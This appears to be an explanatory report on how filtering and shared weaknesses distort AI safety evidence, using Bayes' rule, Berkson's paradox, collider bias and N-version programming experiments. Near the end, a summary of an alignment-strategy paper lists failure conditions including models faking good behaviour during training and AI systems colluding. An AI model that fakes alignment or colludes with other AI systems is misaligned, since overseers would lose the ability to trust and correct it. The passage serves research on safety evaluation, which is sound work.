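# Selection effects in AI safety evidence: how filtering makes independent evidence look correlated or reassuring

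## When two pieces of safety evidence are independent

A selection effect is a difference between what people observe and what is true, caused by a process that determines what they observe. Evidence about AI safety is heavily exposed to selection effects. Developers test models before release, so the public sees only the models that got through. Researchers publish only some of the experiments they run. Companies, users and journalists report only some incidents. Only a surviving observer could note even the absence of an AI catastrophe. Each of these processes is a filter, meaning anything that determines which cases or results an observer sees.

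Filtering does much of its harm when people combine pieces of evidence. A model that has passed two safety tests looks better than a model that has passed one, but how much better depends on whether the two results are independent in the technical sense, which is more exact than the everyday one. Two sound tests that are independent in this sense will usually agree, so their agreement is not in itself a warning sign.

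### One pass and two passes

Suppose that 10% of AI models are safe. This is the base rate, the share of models that are safe before anyone looks at test results. The number is invented, and real safety isn't yes-or-no, but the simplification doesn't matter here. Suppose also that there are two checks, A and B, such as an automated set of dangerous requests and an audit by outside experts. On each check, 90% of safe models pass, and so do 10% of unsafe ones.

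A safe model is therefore nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. A result with a ratio of 1 gives no information about safety. A fail has a ratio of one ninth (10% against 90%), so it is as strong evidence against safety as a pass is for it.

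Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds of safety after the result = odds of safety before it × likelihood ratio of the result*

A 10% chance of safety is odds of 1 to 9. Passing check A multiplies these odds by nine, to 9 to 9, or 50%. This is lower than people tend to expect from a check that gets nine models in ten right, because so few of the models are safe. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 safe ones pass, but so do 90 of the 900 unsafe ones.

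Suppose the model then passes check B as well. If B is independent of A, the factor of nine applies again, the odds become 9 to 1, and the probability of safety rises to 90%. But if B repeats A, because the second evaluator ran the same script with the same settings and got the same output, every model that passed A also passes B, whether or not it is safe. The likelihood ratio of the second pass is then 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

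Many real cases fall between a fresh measurement and a pure repeat. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an everyday example. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a thunderstorm tomorrow. A friend, Alex, says that one is coming, but because Alex is fallible, belief rises only to 68%. Then another friend, Jessie, says the same. Belief should rise to 82% if the two friends relied on separate weather reports, but only to 76% if they relied on the same one. In the shared case, Jessie's statement makes it more certain that the report forecast a storm, but it doesn't make the report more reliable.

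Independent evidence is not always stronger. Pilditch and colleagues cite the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, who found that when nobody knows how reliable an instrument is, repeated readings from it can support a hypothesis more than readings from several different instruments, because consistent readings also suggest that the instrument isn't just producing noise. The example of checks A and B avoids this complication by assuming that both error rates are known.

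### Independence given the truth

Two results are independent evidence if, once we fix whether the system is safe, one tells us nothing about the other. In symbols, for safe models,

*P(pass A and pass B | safe) = P(pass A | safe) × P(pass B | safe)*

and likewise for unsafe models. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It is what allows the likelihood ratios to multiply. In a batch of 1,000 models it produces these counts:

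| Result | Safe models | Unsafe models | All models | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 81 | 9 | 90 | 90% |
| Pass A only | 9 | 81 | 90 | 10% |
| Pass B only | 9 | 81 | 90 | 10% |
| Fail both | 1 | 729 | 730 | 0.1% |

Among the unsafe models, 90 passed A, and nine of those (10%) also passed B. The other 810 failed A, and 81 of those (10%) passed B. An unsafe model's chance of passing B is therefore the same whether it passed or failed A, as the definition requires. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the contrasting case in medicine, where two tests are dependent and the accuracy of the second differs according to the result of the first. If B merely repeated A, the pass rate on B would be 100% for the models that passed A and 0% for those that failed it.

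The results can still be correlated in the batch as a whole. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, call conditional independence "entirely separate from general independence", and illustrate it with a dog owner named Carol. Carol is at home 40% of the time, more often after six in the evening than before, and the dog barks less when she is in. The hour affects the barking only through Carol, so it tells us nothing more about the barking once we know whether she is at home. Without that knowledge, the hour and the barking are correlated, since the dog barks on 50% of occasions before six and 30% after.

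The passer-by can still treat the late hour and the silent dog as independent evidence about whether Carol is at home. Each alone raises the probability that she is from 40% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Together they raise the odds from 2:3 to about 3.4:1, or 77%.

### Why sound checks agree

Checks A and B are correlated in the same way as the clock and the dog. Each check passes 18% of all models. If passing A had nothing to do with passing B, 18% of 18% of the models, or 3.2%, would pass both. In the table, 9% pass both, nearly three times as many. This is expected, because both checks respond to whether a model is safe, and most of the models that pass both do so because they are safe.

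Two checks this accurate cannot be independent across the batch. Only ten of the 100 safe models fail A and only ten fail B, so at least 80 must pass both. Those 80 are 8% of the batch, without counting any unsafe models that pass both.

So correlation alone is no sign of shared error. The thing to look for is agreement beyond what accuracy explains. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, make this point about language models that grade or supervise other language models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with their errors falling at random, agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. For two models with 50% accuracy that floor is 25%. Comparing raw agreement would thus make good models look suspiciously alike. Goel and colleagues start from an existing measure, error consistency, which takes out the expected part:

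*error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. For checks A and B that is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The table shows the same 82% (90 models pass both and 730 fail both), so error consistency is zero. If B repeated A, the two would agree on every model and error consistency would be 1.

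The comparison is clearer within one group at a time. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, on diagnostic tests for animals, takes the share of healthy animals that both tests correctly clear and subtracts the share expected from the tests' known accuracies if the tests were independent. Any surplus is dependence that the animals' health cannot explain. For AI, the equivalent measure is the share of unsafe models that fail both checks. If each check catches 90% of unsafe models, that share is 81% when the checks are independent and 90% when one repeats the other.

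Each check's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many unsafe models pass both. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which studies pairs of AI models judging the same claims, gives the example of two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. For checks A and B, the corresponding range is 1% to 10% of unsafe models, or nine to 90 models in the batch. That difference of nine percentage points lowers the chance that a model passing both checks is safe from 90% to 50%.

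### Three sources of correlation

Two safety results can move together because of the truth, because of some other common cause, or because of a filter.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events tend to occur together and neither causes the other, they share a common cause, and the correlation vanishes once that cause is held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for his example of a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad one time in ten. Each actor falls seriously ill with probability 80% when it is bad and 10% when it is not. Both are therefore ill 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. The correlation disappears within the occasions with bad food and within those with good food. The same arithmetic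 applies to the two checks, with safety as the common cause instead of bad food.

Evaluators hope that two verdicts agree because both reflect whether the model is safe. The verdicts can also share other causes, such as flawed test questions that both evaluators used, or a single measurement that one evaluator copied from the other. These causes can keep the verdicts correlated even after conditioning on whether the model is safe, so the verdicts are not conditionally independent.

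A filter can produce a correlation without any shared cause. If two unrelated traits both affect whether a case reaches the observer, they may look correlated among the cases the observer sees. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, describes selection bias as "the most familiar exception" to Reichenbach's principle, and adds that selection can also remove a real correlation.

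The size of a correlation is not enough to identify its cause, and the right response depends on the cause. If two results agree because both reflect the truth, no correction is needed. If they agree because of another common cause, the second result deserves less weight. If they agree because of a filter, someone has to find out which cases are missing, or at least how they were filtered out.

### How a filter changes what evidence means

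The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* opens with an angler who nets a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches. Whether the catch shows that the pond holds no fish much smaller than that depends on the net. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that half the fish are shorter than six inches. If the net takes fish at random, a hundred long fish in a row would be extremely improbable under this hypothesis, so the catch is close to proof that small fish are rare. If the mesh lets small fish escape, the angler would have caught a hundred long fish under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the catch is no evidence about whether small fish are rare.

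The reasoning about the bucket also applies to a file of passed safety tests. The likelihood ratio has to compare the probability of *seeing* the file if the systems are safe with the probability of seeing it if they are not, and both probabilities depend on how the filter works.

A filter can distort the apparent level of safety, and it can create a false correlation between pieces of evidence. Researchers seem to watch for the first error more than the second. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) note in *Collider scope* that, for large health studies, it is widely accepted that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but many people assume it has little effect on associations between variables. The batch of 1,000 models shows that one error can occur without the other.

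Filtering can make a pass look too reassuring even when the checks remain independent given the truth. Suppose developers quietly abandon 800 of the 900 unsafe models before any outsider hears of them, for reasons unrelated to checks A and B. Outsiders then see 200 models, half of them safe. Check A passes 90 of the safe models and ten of the unsafe ones, so outsiders find that a model with one pass is safe 90% of the time. For a new model that has not been through this filtering, the figure is still 50%. The checks' error rates have not changed, but the base rate of safe models among those outsiders see is too high.

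Filtering can create a false correlation. Suppose the staff of a database covering all 1,000 models discard every case where A and B disagree, because they assume conflicting results must be measurement errors. This removes 180 models and leaves 820, of which 82 are safe. The share of safe models is still the correct 10%, but the two checks now always agree. An analyst who saw only the passes and fails in this database would conclude that B merely repeats A, and would give a model with two passes a 50% chance of being safe, when the correct figure is 90%.

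## How a filter creates correlation: Berkson's paradox and colliders

The database staff created a false correlation by comparing the two results and deleting every pair that disagreed. Berkson's paradox can arise without such a comparison, and its standard example comes from hospitals.

### Berkson's hospital

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher divides the animals into two groups, treats one, and observes the results. A researcher using hospital records starts after everything has happened, including whatever brought each patient to the hospital. Berkson (1946) pointed out in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* that both kinds of study produce a table of four counts, but that the tables may need different interpretations.

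His example was diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) adapts one of his scenarios. In a population of ten million, 1% of people have diabetes, 3% have cholecystitis, and the two diseases are unrelated. The hospital sample contains 0.93% of the people with both diseases, 0.56% of those with diabetes alone, 0.45% of those with cholecystitis alone and 0.41% of those with neither. In this sample, 4.9% of the diabetics have cholecystitis, compared with 3.3% of the other patients. A doctor who saw only these patients would find a link between the diseases that doesn't exist in the population.

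The odds ratio, the usual measure of association between two yes-or-no traits, is the odds of having the second trait among people with the first, divided by the odds among people without the first. A value of 1 means no association. In this scenario it is 1 in the population and 1.5 in the hospital. The false correlation here is positive, but other admission rates would have made it negative, which is how people often describe Berkson's paradox.

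Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, noted that many papers had cited Berkson's argument over thirty years before anyone demonstrated the effect in real data. The demonstration came from Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, a team that included Sackett. They used household interviews with random samples of the general population. The interviewers had asked about illnesses and also about recent hospital stays, so the same survey supplied both the population and the hospital sample. The best-known result concerns respiratory disease and locomotor disease (disease of the bones and organs of movement):

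| Diseases | People surveyed | In hospital in the past six months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Respiratory only | 207 | 15 | 7% |
| Locomotor only | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9% |

Among all 2,784 people the odds ratio is (17 × 2,376)/(207 × 184), or 1.06. Among the 257 who had been in hospital it is (5 × 219)/(15 × 18), or 4.06.

The teaching notes *Collider bias* give the usual explanation, that each disease puts people in hospital. Sackett's counts don't fit this very well, because people with only one of the diseases were about as likely to have been in hospital as people with neither. Only people with both were clearly more likely to have been. The counts are also small. If three people with both diseases had been in hospital instead of five, the odds ratio would have been 2.4.

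In the same survey, people with allergic or metabolic disease were more likely than others to report fatigue (odds ratio 1.89), but among people who had been in hospital, those with these diseases were less likely to report it (0.37). The second figure depends on a single patient who had both such a disease and fatigue, and one more patient like that would have doubled it. Sackett's tables are good evidence that a filter can shift an association in either direction, but they don't reliably show how large the shift usually is in hospitals.

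Death can also be the filter. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes how a professor, Henschen, concluded from autopsy records that arteriosclerosis and cancer tend not to occur together. A statistician and a physician, Willem van der Linden, then used a small numerical example to show that different risks of dying could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

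### Colliders

The causal structure of Berkson's hospital is

*diabetes → in hospital ← cholecystitis*

Two arrows meet at "in hospital", which makes it a collider, a variable that two others both influence. The structure behind checks A and B in the previous section was

*result of A ← model is safe → result of B*

There, safety is a common cause, and holding it fixed removes the correlation. Holding a collider fixed can instead create one, which is why the two diseases are unrelated in the population but correlated when we look only at patients. The difference is that the causal arrows point out of a common cause and into a collider.

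*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) explains the effect with a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among people with heart disease, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their disease. The same happens among people who take a drug prescribed for heart disease, since taking the drug is a consequence of heart disease, the collider.

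Hernán and colleagues propose reserving the term "selection bias" for errors with this structure. This report uses "selection effect" more broadly, to include filters that only change how common safe models appear to be.

The two traits don't have to affect the filter directly. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a hypothetical researcher who looks up at the sky in front of some pedestrians, chosen at random, and records whether they look up too. She analyses only the pedestrians who later consent to the use of their data. Shy people are less likely to look up and less likely to consent. People who saw her look up feel tricked, so they are also less likely to consent. Those who still consent are mostly not shy, so they tend to be people who would have looked up anyway. Her looking up then appears to influence other people even if it has no effect. Random assignment doesn't prevent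 this, because the filter comes after it.

Analysts can also create the correlation even with complete data. In *Colliding with Collider Bias*, Rasooly, Moonesinghe and Khoury point out that researchers often do this inadvertently by controlling for a variable that comes after the one they are studying. Suppose a model's overall safety rating depends on its results in two unrelated tests. An analyst who compares only models with the same rating, thinking this is fairer, will find that models that do better on one test do worse on the other.

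### The selection odds ratio

For two yes-or-no traits there is an exact rule for what a filter does. Let N11 be the number of cases in the population with both traits, N10 the number with only the first, N01 the number with only the second, and N00 the number with neither. Let s11, s10, s01 and s00 be the chances that a case of each kind gets through the filter. The sample will contain about N11 × s11 cases with both traits, and so on for the other three groups. The odds ratio in the sample is then

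*(N11 s11 × N00 s00) / (N10 s10 × N01 s01)*

which rearranges to

*[(N11 × N00) / (N10 × N01)] × [(s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)]*

The first bracket is the true odds ratio, and the second is the selection odds ratio, the factor by which the filter multiplies the true one. Nguyen and colleagues note that epidemiologists have long known this result for traits that are truly related. For unrelated traits, the first bracket is 1, so the odds ratio in the sample equals the selection odds ratio.

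In Sackett's first example, the selection odds ratio is about 3.8, which raises the observed odds ratio from 1.06 to 4.06. In his second, it is about 0.19, which lowers the observed odds ratio from 1.89 to 0.37.

Under this rule, the overall share of cases the filter removes doesn't matter, because cutting all four chances by the same proportion changes nothing. A random sample of one case in a thousand doesn't create this distortion, while a sample that includes most of the population can be badly distorted. How common the traits are doesn't matter either.

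Because the filter multiplies whatever association is already there, it can also hide a real one. In the batch of 1,000 models from the previous section, the odds ratio between checks A and B is (90 × 730)/(90 × 90), or 8.1. Suppose a database includes every model that passed at least one check but only 90 of the 730 that failed both, because few people write up such models. Each of the four pass/fail groups now has 90 models, and the odds ratio is exactly 1. Both checks are right nine times in ten, but they look unrelated in the database, so an analyst might well decide that one of them doesn't measure safety at all.

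### Four filters on two unrelated tests

Suppose 400 models take two tests. The privacy test checks whether they leak personal data, and the chemistry test checks whether they refuse to help make poisons. Half the models pass each test and the results are unrelated, so each of the four combinations of pass and fail contains 100 models. The table shows what remains after each of four filters.

| Filter | Pass both | Privacy only | Chemistry only | Fail both | Odds ratio |
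|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Passed at least one test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate reviewers | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Release gate with exceptions | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreements published more often | 100 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 16 |

In the first case, a developer shortlists every model that passed at least one test. On the shortlist, half of the models that passed the privacy test also passed the chemistry test, while all of the models that failed the privacy test passed the chemistry test. It looks as if training a model to protect privacy makes it worse at refusing chemistry requests. If one in ten of the models that failed both tests also got onto the shortlist, the odds ratio would be 0.1, which is still a strong negative association.

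In the second case, a model needs approval from two reviewers who decide independently. The first approves every model that passed the privacy test and half of those that failed it. The second considers only the chemistry test, and approves 60% of the models that passed it and 20% of those that failed. A model's chance of getting both approvals is the product of the two reviewers' approval rates, so the selection odds ratio is (0.6 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.3), or 1. Among approved models, 75% passed the chemistry test whether or not they passed the privacy test, compared with 50% of all models. The filter therefore exaggerates how good the models are without creating any correlation between the two test results.

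The third filter is a release gate. The developer releases every model that passes both tests and, perhaps because of deadlines, one in ten of the others. Among released models, 91% of those that passed the privacy test also passed the chemistry test, compared with 50% of those that failed it. An outsider might infer that both results have a common cause, such as a careful safety team. The odds ratio is 1 divided by the share of failing models that are released, so it is 10 here and would be 100 if the developer released only one in a hundred of them. If the developer made no exceptions, every released model would have passed both tests, and the correlation would be undefined because neither result would vary.

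The choice of measure also matters with this filter. If 90% of models passed each test instead of half, the odds ratio among released models would still be 10, but the ordinary correlation coefficient would drop from 0.41 to 0.09 because the sample would contain so few failures.

In the last case, researchers follow a milder version of the database staff's rule. They publish every result where the two tests agree, but only a quarter of those where they disagree. In the published record, 80% of the models that passed the privacy test also passed the chemistry test, compared with 20% of those that failed it. This filter would be hard to spot, because anyone who checked each test separately would find the same publication rate for passes and fails. Researchers publish results for 125 of the 200 models that passed the privacy test and 125 of the 200 that failed it, and the numbers are the same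 for the chemistry test.

All four filters have the same causal diagram, with an arrow from each test to "in the sample". The diagram shows that a false correlation is possible, but not its direction. Hernán and colleagues illustrate this with two mechanisms. If either of two causes is enough to produce an outcome (an "or" mechanism), the causes are negatively correlated among the cases with that outcome. If the outcome needs both causes (an "and" mechanism), they are positively correlated. The shortlist is close to the first mechanism and the release gate to the second. Finding the direction takes some knowledge of the four chances of getting through. The false correlation is positive if s11 is larger than s10 × s01 / s00 and negative if it is smaller.

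Nguyen and colleagues prove a weaker rule that requires knowing only whether each trait raises or lowers the chance of getting through the filter. If both traits always raise it, the false correlation must be negative among the cases that got through, among those left behind, or among both. With the release gate, it is negative among those left behind. None of the 270 models the developer held back passed both tests, so every held-back model that passed the privacy test failed the chemistry test.

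### Filtering on a total score

Many tests give a score instead of a pass or fail, and a common filter is a minimum total. Take two independent scores, X and Y, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Define the standardised sum and difference as

*T = (X + Y)/√2 and D = (X − Y)/√2*

T and D also have variance 1, and for normal scores they are independent of each other. A filter that depends only on the total changes the variance of T to some new value v and leaves D alone. Since X is (T + D)/√2 and Y is (T − D)/√2, after filtering

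*covariance of X and Y = (v − 1)/2*

*variance of X = variance of Y = (v + 1)/2*

and dividing the first by the second gives

*correlation = (v − 1)/(v + 1)*

With a minimum total, v is always below 1, because cutting off one end of a normal distribution makes it narrower. The correlation is therefore negative:

| Models that get through | v | Correlation between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 0.71 | −0.17 |
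| Top 50% | 0.36 | −0.47 |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | −0.71 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | −0.82 |

Even a lenient filter on the total score from two tests creates a noticeable negative correlation between the scores. A strict filter can make two unrelated abilities look like a steep trade-off, because the models that pass have nearly the same total, so a model that scores a point higher on one test must score about a point lower on the other.

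The formula works for any filter on the total. If a journal publishes results for only the best and worst tenths of models, because the rest are less interesting, v rises to 3.2 and the correlation becomes +0.53.

A small change to a selection rule can determine whether it creates a correlation. Suppose models' scores on two tests are independent, and one developer requires an above-average total while another requires an above-average score on each test. Among the models that pass, the scores have a correlation of −0.47 under the first rule and zero under the second. The second rule creates no correlation because it applies a separate threshold to each score, so the chance of meeting both is the product of the chances of meeting each.

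If the scores have a true correlation r, and are jointly normal, the same steps lead to

*correlation after filtering = [v(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [v(1 + r) + (1 − r)]*

The correlation among models that pass the filter is zero when r equals (1 − v)/(1 + v). A true correlation of 0.47 disappears if only the top half of models pass, and one of 0.71 disappears if only the top tenth do. These figures assume a normal distribution, which makes the sum and the difference independent. Real benchmark scores often bunch up near the maximum, and for those the formula is only a rough guide.

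### When a collider creates no correlation

Conditioning on a collider does not always create a correlation, although people often say it does. The two separate reviewers are a counterexample, and epidemiologists know of others like it. *Causal Inference* describes an operation that affects survival by removing a tumour, and a gene variant that affects it by raising the risk of a heart attack. If the two causes of death are fully separate, a patient's chance of surviving is the chance of not dying from the tumour times the chance of not dying from a heart attack, so the operation and the variant are still unrelated among the survivors.

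They are related among the dead, however. In general, if both traits affect who gets through, the correlation can be absent on one side of the filter but not on both. To prove this for unrelated traits, suppose there is no correlation on either side. Among the cases that get through, this means s11 × s00 = s10 × s01. Among the rest, it means (1 − s11)(1 − s00) = (1 − s10)(1 − s01). Expanding the second equation and subtracting the first gives s11 + s00 = s10 + s01. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and the same product must be the same pair, so s11 equals either s10 or s01. If s11 equals s10, then s00 equals s01, and the second trait doesn't affect who gets through. If s11 equals s01, the first trait doesn't, so in both cases the filter isn't a collider.

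The models the reviewers rejected confirm this. Of these, 40 passed both tests, 80 passed only the privacy test, 70 passed only the chemistry test and 90 failed both, which gives an odds ratio of 0.64.

This makes the exception fragile, because most samples contain some cases from the other side of the filter. Suppose journalists write about every model the reviewers approved and half of those they rejected. The four groups in the news then contain 80, 60, 65 and 55 models, in the same order, and the odds ratio is 1.13. This correlation is small, but approval alone created none. Few people know the four chances well enough to be confident that they multiply exactly.

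A firmer reason to expect no correlation is that one of the variables does not affect selection. Walter (1980), in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies*, showed that the bias may be negligible if the risk factor under study does not directly cause hospitalisation. Rasooly and colleagues discuss a study of 4,480 people diagnosed with COVID-19, which found no significant association between certain blood-pressure drugs and death or severe disease. If the drugs made people more likely to catch the virus, diagnosis would be a collider, and studying only diagnosed people could have hidden a real harm. To address this, the researchers showed that the drugs were not associated with greater susceptibility.

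That check is sensible but incomplete. The filter that favoured agreements would have passed it, because neither test affected publication on average, only in combination with the other. The rule guarantees a selection odds ratio of 1 only if a trait makes no difference to entry *whatever the value of the other trait*. It is easier to see why researchers would prefer to publish consistent results than why a diagnosis would depend on a drug in this way.

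### How large the false correlation can be

For some time, epidemiologists thought that colliders did little harm in practice. The Society for Epidemiologic Research's annotated reading list *selection bias 2* (2017) traces this view to a 2003 paper by Sander Greenland that compared bias from colliders with bias from common causes. Nguyen and colleagues note that Greenland assumed the two traits don't interact on the odds scale, meaning that each one multiplies the odds of getting through by a fixed factor. Under this assumption, moderate effects produce little bias. If half of the cases with neither trait get through and each trait doubles the odds, the chances are 50% with neither trait, 67% with either one alone and 80% with both, and the selection odds ratio is 0.9. Even if each trait multiplies the odds by five, the ratio falls only to about 0.7.

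The false covariance between two traits is often even weaker when the filter depends on their hidden causes rather than on the traits themselves. Nguyen and colleagues show that it equals the covariance between the hidden causes after filtering, multiplied by the effect of each cause on its trait. If each cause changes the chance of its trait by 30 percentage points, the covariance between the traits is only 9% of the covariance between the causes.

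Later work made the problem look more serious. A paper on the same reading list proposes that collider bias had reversed the sign of an association, creating a paradox that had baffled researchers for decades. In the example Nguyen and colleagues give, smoking during pregnancy appears to *protect* low-birth-weight babies from dying. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do other conditions that also raise a baby's risk of death. If a small baby's mother didn't smoke, one of those conditions is more likely to be present.

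*Collider bias* reports a similar reversal for obesity, from work by Banack and Kaufman. In a large US health survey, obese people were 1.24 times as likely to die as others, but among people with cardiovascular disease the figure was 0.79. The filter may not fully explain either reversal. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the causal structure behind the birth-weight figures may be more complicated, since smoking and low birth weight may each affect mortality directly.

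The disagreement over size is partly about which filters people have in mind, because the limits on the selection odds ratio depend on how strict the filter is. Suppose having either trait never lowers a case's chance of getting through. Then s11 is at least as large as s10, and s01 is at most 1, so the selection odds ratio cannot be lower than s00. For example, a filter that lets through 80% of the cases with neither trait can't push the odds ratio of two unrelated traits below 0.8. By similar reasoning, the selection odds ratio cannot be higher than 1/s10 or 1/s01, whichever is smaller. If at least half of the models that passed only the privacy test reach the public, the release gate can at most double the odds ratio. The odds ratio reached 10 because the developer held back 90% of those models.

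## Safety checks that share a real weakness

The false correlation at the release gate would disappear if outsiders could see every model. But two checks can be correlated even in complete data, because they make mistakes about the same models. Suppose that 5% of unsafe models pass both check A and check B, instead of the 1% that independence implies. Each check alone is as accurate as before. In the batch of 1,000 models, 45 unsafe models and 81 safe ones pass both checks, so a model with two passes has a 64% chance of being safe, down from 90%. The first pass still has a likelihood ratio of 9, but the second has a ratio of only 1.8, because an unsafe model that has passed A now has a 50% chance of passing B.

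Looking for missing models won't help here, but a check with different blind spots would.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority is wrong on only about three inputs in a million.

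In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program they trusted.

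Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one version to fail, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Two inputs each caused eight versions to fail. Some pairs were much further from independence than the total suggests. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, written in California, failed on all of them, although it failed on only 936 of the million inputs overall. Independent failures would have produced less than one shared failure on average.

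Programs that contained the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. More than one programmer also overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program failed too.

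The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using diverse versions improves reliability over a single version, but no agreement on by how much. The question has become practical again because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply.

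### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. The chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a random input is the average of θ(x), which we can call p. Two versions chosen independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

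*P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)*

If failures were independent, the probability that both versions fail would be p² alone. The variance raises it above p² unless every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all versions fail on them, and that no version fails on anything else. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

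Two versions fail independently on any one input, but the input's difficulty is a common cause of their failures. The same formula applies to safety checks if unsafe models replace inputs and θ is the share of possible checks that a given unsafe model would fool. In the reworked example, p is 10%, so independence predicts that 1% of unsafe models fool both checks. The other four percentage points are the variance of θ, which arises because some unsafe models are much harder to catch than others.

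Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same pool of programmers. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends their model to versions written by deliberately different methods, and finds that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. The chance of a joint failure then depends on the covariance between an input's difficulty under one method and its difficulty under the other. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a reason to pair a behavioural test of an AI model with an inspection of its internals, instead of adding a second behavioural test.

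### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far alignment techniques share weaknesses. They study methods for making models safe, but the same arithmetic applies to safety evaluations. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

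The paper considers seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- developers are unwilling or unable to bear its cost
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude with each other
- something triggers emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
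- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

Dung and Mai then went through seven techniques and judged, by argument, which conditions threaten each one.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the answers they like | 5 | 0 |
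| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains on the results | 2 | 0 |
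| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

The techniques that fit most easily into current practice fail under almost all the same conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share every failure condition, and human feedback shares all of them except collusion. Debate and representation engineering look complementary, since both fail only when good behaviour doesn't carry over. Every other technique also fails under that condition except Scientist AI, whose drawback, according to Dung and Mai, is that it would probably produce less capable systems.

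These are judgements, and some are unstable. For example, the paper's table lists iterated amplification as prone to neither faked good behaviour nor collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. Even a correct table would give little information about how often two techniques fail together, as the programmers' mistake with cosines shows. Suppose that two techniques each fail 10% of the time, that one condition defeats both whenever it arises, and that their other failures are independent. The table would be the same whether the condition arises 1% of the time or 9% of the time, but the techniques would fail together 1.8% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

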